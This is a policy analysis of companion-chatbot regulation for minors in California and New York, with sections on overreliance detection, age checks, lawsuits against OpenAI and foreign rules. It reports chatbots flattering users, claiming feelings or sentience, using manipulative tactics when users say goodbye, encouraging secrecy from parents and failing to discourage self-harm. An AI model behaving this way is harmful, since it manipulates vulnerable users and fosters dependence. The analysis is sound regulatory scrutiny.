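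Experts on child development seem to think in a similar way. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 parents and experts, who read extracts from young people's real chats on Character.AI. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts looked at how often it came up and for how long. The experts' approach makes sense for dependence, but the parents' caution is easier to defend for suicide, because waiting for a pattern could be fatal.

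Software can detect overreliance automatically, but imperfectly. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 overreliance behaviours in at least one set-up. The hardest of the 12 to detect was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which was also the most common. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Ordinary affection can look very much like dependence in a transcript.

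False alarms are a bigger problem when over-dependence is rare. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are too dependent on a chatbot, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 135 dependent users and about 1,000 others, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong. If 5% of users were too dependent, as might be the case on a companion app, about 83% of the same detector's warnings would be right.

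Nguyen and colleagues want stronger evidence before a chatbot responds more intrusively. If a user keeps deferring to the companion, it could ask for their own view before giving advice, which does little harm if the detector is wrong. Restricting access or contacting someone else needs much stronger evidence than an automatic warning provides. Many of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed preferred gentle redirection to abrupt refusals.

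Experts and parents disagreed more about when to tell parents. Experts wanted to alert other people only in a crisis, but parents also wanted to know about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying. Broad alerts might help a parent step in early, but a teenager who expects to be reported may stop confiding or find another app. Narrow alerts can also fail. Brinsa describes a small test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations.

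Monitoring over time also requires a company to analyse its users' most intimate conversations. The company could use the same analysis to protect a dependent user or to sell to them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, giving users control over it and guarding against its use for personalisation or engagement. Unless outsiders can inspect the company's systems, users will have to trust it to keep the two uses separate.

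## What do the laws now require, and will they work?

California and New York already require companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are artificial and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. In 2027 both states will also start to regulate how chatbots talk to under-18s. The new rules target features that seem to create attachment, so they are more likely to work than disclosure alone. But they depend on age checks, parts of New York's law are vague, and adults gain little from any of them.

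### Two states, four laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) has the text. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which adds much more detailed protections for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets them out.

New York's first law has applied since November 2025. Its main provisions are New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), which requires operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), which requires them to respond to suicidal messages. The governor signed a stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*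 (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June.

| What the law regulates | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York's 2025 law | New York S9051B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | A notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; for known minors, a reminder every three hours | Repeated notices to under-18s during long sessions | A notice to everyone, up to once a day and every three hours of continued use | No deceiving minors about what the chatbot is |
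| Crisis response | A plan for suicidal messages, including referral to a helpline | For children in imminent danger, an alert to a parent or a direct link to a helpline | A plan for detecting suicidal messages, including referral | No promoting or facilitating self-harm |
| Design | No sexually explicit images for known minors | Limits on memory, notifications and time; 14 behaviours to prevent | – | 12 banned features |
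| Age | Child protections apply only if the company knows the user is a minor | The company determines each user's age or protects everyone as a child | – | The company confirms that a user is an adult before offering banned features |
| Audit and reporting | Yearly figures on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Risk assessments from July 2027 and independent audits by 2029 | – | – |

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. As the two laws are written, children in California will therefore have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than in 2026. The duty to have a plan for suicidal messages continues throughout.

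### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

Disclosure costs a company little and does not require it to know anything about the user. It could help someone who is confused about what they are talking to. However, a notice every three hours is a weak safeguard against a chatbot that claims to be sentient between notices. SB 1119 and S9051B address the problem more directly by restricting chatbots from making such claims to children.

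Reminders do much less for the many users who become attached while knowing that they are talking to a program. A three-hour reminder would also appear in few conversations, since even lonely users' conversations averaged only about half an hour in De Freitas and colleagues' Cleverbot data. New York's notice at the start of the day's first conversation would reach far more people, though they would probably soon learn to ignore it.

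### Crisis plans cover what companies already do best

Both states' first laws bar a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it has a plan for responding to suicidal messages. This is the most valuable protection for adults because it applies to every user. But referring someone to a helpline is only part of a good response, as the allegations in the Raine case illustrate.

In Juneja and Lomidze's tests, Replika handled explicit talk of suicide far better than withdrawal from other people. A law that only requires a response to suicidal messages would miss most failures to handle withdrawal. The newer laws cover some of these failures for minors. S9051B bans encouragement to self-isolate, and SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots discouraging children from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

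SB 243 will also require companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that users are in more distress or that the software has become better at detecting it. The count also leaves out users in distress whom the software failed to detect.

If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 lets it choose between alerting a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a helpline. It need not alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and if it does alert them, it must tell the child. After a death or serious self-harm linked to a chatbot's conversations, the company must keep the relevant records for at least three years, so families and researchers would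 depend less on whatever it happened to save.

### What New York's law bans

Eight of the twelve "unsafe AI companion features" in S9051B involve personalisation, human-like talk or flattery. The example replies below are invented.

| Target | What the law bans for minors | A reply it could cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like talk | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was so happy when you logged on." |
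| Human-like talk | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "As your friend, I think you should tell him." |
| Human-like talk | Presenting replies as its own opinions or making emotional appeals, even when the user asks | "I like your second poem better." |
| Human-like talk | Raising the user's emotions without being asked | "You seem quiet. Are you sad?" |
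| Human-like talk | Deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature | "There is a real me in here." |
| Human-like talk | Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation | – |
| Personalisation | Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | "How did the exam go yesterday?" |
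| Flattery | Flattering the user or being sycophantic | "Nobody understands people the way you do." |

The remaining four cover replies that promote or facilitate self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement of secrecy or isolation; sexually explicit material; and putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

The emphasis on human-like talk fits the British trial, in which friendliness affected attachment much more than memory did. Limiting memory could still make chatbots safer, because those that Moore and colleagues tested more often failed to discourage self-harm when they had a longer history with the user.

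But New York's memory ban, S9051B, is too blunt. It has no exception for safety, so if a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the law as written would stop it from taking that into account on Tuesday. SB 1119 also turns memory off by default, but its definition of memory leaves out information that a company needs to keep a child safe. Unlike S9051B, it lets parents turn memory back on. A company can also provide memory by default to 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening their protections.

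The ban on opinions may change chatbots' wording more than their influence on users. A chatbot could replace "I like your second poem better" with "The second poem is stronger", which might sway a student just as much. The first ban in the table could also rule out harmless role-play, such as a student interviewing a historical figure for a school project.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, makes a broader criticism in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. She argues that the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, it does not define flattery, so a company cannot easily tell whether praising a child's essay is allowed. The attorney general can issue clearer rules. Her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on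 Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), so it should know what the drafters intended.

### How California regulates the same behaviour

SB 1119 is more flexible. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 behaviours, so a single bad reply would not necessarily break the law. It restricts flattery only if the praise is excessive for the context. The list also includes claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

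Two of the banned behaviours closely match what researchers have found in companion apps. A chatbot must not discourage a child from taking breaks, which should cover most of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The rule may not cover the promise of "one more thing", the tactic that kept people talking longest, because the chatbot doesn't openly ask them to stay. A chatbot also must not ask a child to spend money to maintain the relationship.

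By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the limits. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, but a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's. Little direct evidence supports the two-hour limit, because researchers have not run trials that assign teenagers to different amounts of use.

### Why the laws reach ChatGPT

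S9051B applies to a "covered AI companion", which is any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT fits this definition. A system can be covered even if the company doesn't market it as a companion and it can't sustain a relationship.

The exemptions are unlikely to help a general-purpose assistant. One covers tools that a company offers solely for customer service, and another covers those solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. Both apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics, and ChatGPT can discuss a break-up as well as help with a spreadsheet. A third exemption, for a business's internal use, does not cover a teenager using ChatGPT at home. No court has yet ruled on how far the definition extends.

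California's definition is narrower, covering only chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong still expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what the company built it for.

The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The objection has some force, but a covered product may still serve minors if it avoids the banned features. A maths tutoring app does not need to claim to have feelings. Because tutoring is a professional relationship, the app might have more trouble with the ban on implying one.

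A broad definition also makes sense because a law limited to products that companies advertise as companions would miss most of the people who confide in AI.

### Age checks and their cost to privacy

The two newer laws work only if companies can tell who is under 18. SB 1119 relies mainly on a signal from the user's device. Operating systems will have to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, and apps will receive an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. The bracket reveals very little about the user, but it can be wrong. If a child used a phone that a parent had set up as their own, the app would receive the parent's age bracket.

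Browsers may not supply this signal, so companies will often have to meet a stricter standard on the web. Eichen and Leong write that California's proposed rules would accept facial analysis, official identification or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Asking only for a date of birth would not be enough. The same chatbot could therefore be harder for a child to use in a browser than in an app.

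New York will not accept a user's own claim to be an adult either. Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, a company must offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards and may not use it for anything else, unless another law requires it to.

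Privacy matters more here than on most websites because a company could link a person's face or identity card to what they have confided. The deletion rule reduces this danger, but users must trust the company to follow it. In New York, adults who refuse an age check will get the version for minors. Someone with a Replika partner who refuses could lose its memory of their relationship and its declarations of love.

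SB 1119 lets a company avoid checking ages if it gives every user the child protections. A company that excludes children only has to check ages and publicly explain how it does so. Character.AI had already chosen to exclude under-18s from open-ended chats, and the law gives other companies a reason to do the same.

### Audits that start late

SB 1119 requires an independent audit of each company's child protections by January 2029 and every two years after that. It also requires one before any major update that increases the risk to children.

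Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. That probably covers most dedicated companion apps, so that only large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta will be audited. Small companies cannot easily pay for audits, but Replika and its competitors are the products most clearly designed to create a bond with users. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, and the attorney general needs a reason to request the full report.

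Earlier versions of the bill, summarised in the digests on CalMatters (2026), included a general duty to ensure that a companion did not pose an unreasonable risk to children and allowed families to seek punitive damages. The final law dropped both. Families can still sue for actual harm, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

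In New York, only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. How well the law works will depend heavily on how many cases the attorney general's office has the staff and the will to bring.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC also asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, limit harm to children and use what people tell their chatbots.

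The companies' answers to the FTC could be very useful, because companies hold most of the evidence on how people use companions. But the FTC used a power meant for broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Its list of companies also leaves out the makers of Replika and Chai.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency has not said whether the investigation covers companionship.

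### Eight states sue OpenAI

States can also act without a law on companion chatbots. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly under consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.

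The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents about it.

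OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. If so, the suits are a poor guide to the current product's safety, though the timing would not excuse earlier misleading claims. Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

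These cases partly avoid the difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, because the states can focus on whether OpenAI's safety claims were misleading. They also cover adults. The results could matter well beyond the eight states, as similar lawsuits against Meta ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures. But the courts have not yet tested the allegations against OpenAI.

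### Europe, China and Australia

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would protect only minors from designs that encourage emotional dependence. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which it had planned as an update of consumer law to address manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Consumer law also covers adults, so this act could give them some of the protection that the KIDS Act doesn't. Neither proposal will bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

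China has considered much more active intervention. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules that covered adults as well as children. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and step in when someone showed signs of dependence. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. A company could follow such rules only by monitoring its users' emotions closely, which would seriously intrude on their privacy, especially in a country where the state has wide access to companies' data.

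Australia has concentrated on content. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual material and material that promotes self-harm. The codes took effect in March 2026. They are easier to apply than a ban on simulated friendship, but they probably still allow a companion to tell a 14-year-old that it missed her.

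### Could free-speech challenges succeed?

American companies may argue that a law restricting what chatbots say violates the First Amendment. Early in the Garcia case, the judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but other courts do not have to follow her.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how a challenge might go. In 2011 the court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free-speech rights. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. New York's restrictions on sexual material for minors are therefore probably more likely to survive than its ban on a chatbot's opinions. Limits on notifications, session length and the reuse of personal data may also be easier to defend, because they regulate how a product works more than what it expresses.

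Under both S9051B and SB 1119, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. New York could lose its ban on opinions and still keep its rules on self-harm and memory.

Federal politics also threatens state laws. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, Levy reports, and Congress could pass a law that overrides theirs. But regulating companion chatbots has support from both parties. New York's Assembly passed S9051B unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

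### Teenagers who rely on companions for support

Some teenagers who use companions for emotional support may feel unable to talk to anyone else. For example, a teenager hiding their sexuality from hostile parents could lose a source of comfort if companies exclude under-18s or let parents control access.

California's law limits this loss. A chatbot may still give a child information about abuse, neglect or bullying, and a teenager without a linked parent account can use it for up to two hours a day. The loss would be greater if companies decided it was simpler to ban minors. New York's law would also leave a permitted chatbot less able to help, because it could not bring up a child's emotions unprompted or remember a problem the child mentioned the day before.

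The long trials of companion chatbots mostly recruited adults, so it is hard to say how much support teenagers could lose. Some teenagers will also move to apps that don't follow the rules, and those apps may be more dangerous than the ones they left.

Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could test whether they work by surveying teenagers in New York, California and a state without such laws before and after each set of rules begins. They could then compare changes in the teenagers' loneliness, sleep and use of other apps. This would work only if companies keep different versions for different states, because applying the strictest rules everywhere would leave no comparison group.

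### What adults are left with

Companion apps must in some cases tell adult users that the companion is artificial, and must refer them to a helpline if they mention suicide. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can also sue for at least $1,000. Companies may still train companions to flatter adult users, express jealousy or plead with them not to leave, unless a court finds that this breaks general consumer law.

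Lawmakers have good reason to treat adults differently, because many adults knowingly choose a companion that acts like a partner, and banning simulated affection would take that choice away. But this does not justify tactics that work against what the user has chosen. Lawmakers could ban pressuring users to stay after they have said goodbye, or selling them things by threatening the relationship, and adults would still be free to have whatever companion they liked.

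The laws also do not address the distress of losing a companion. None of the four requires a company to warn people before it changes or shuts down their companion, or to help them save their conversations. A notice period would protect both adults and teenagers without requiring an age check or a definition of flattery.
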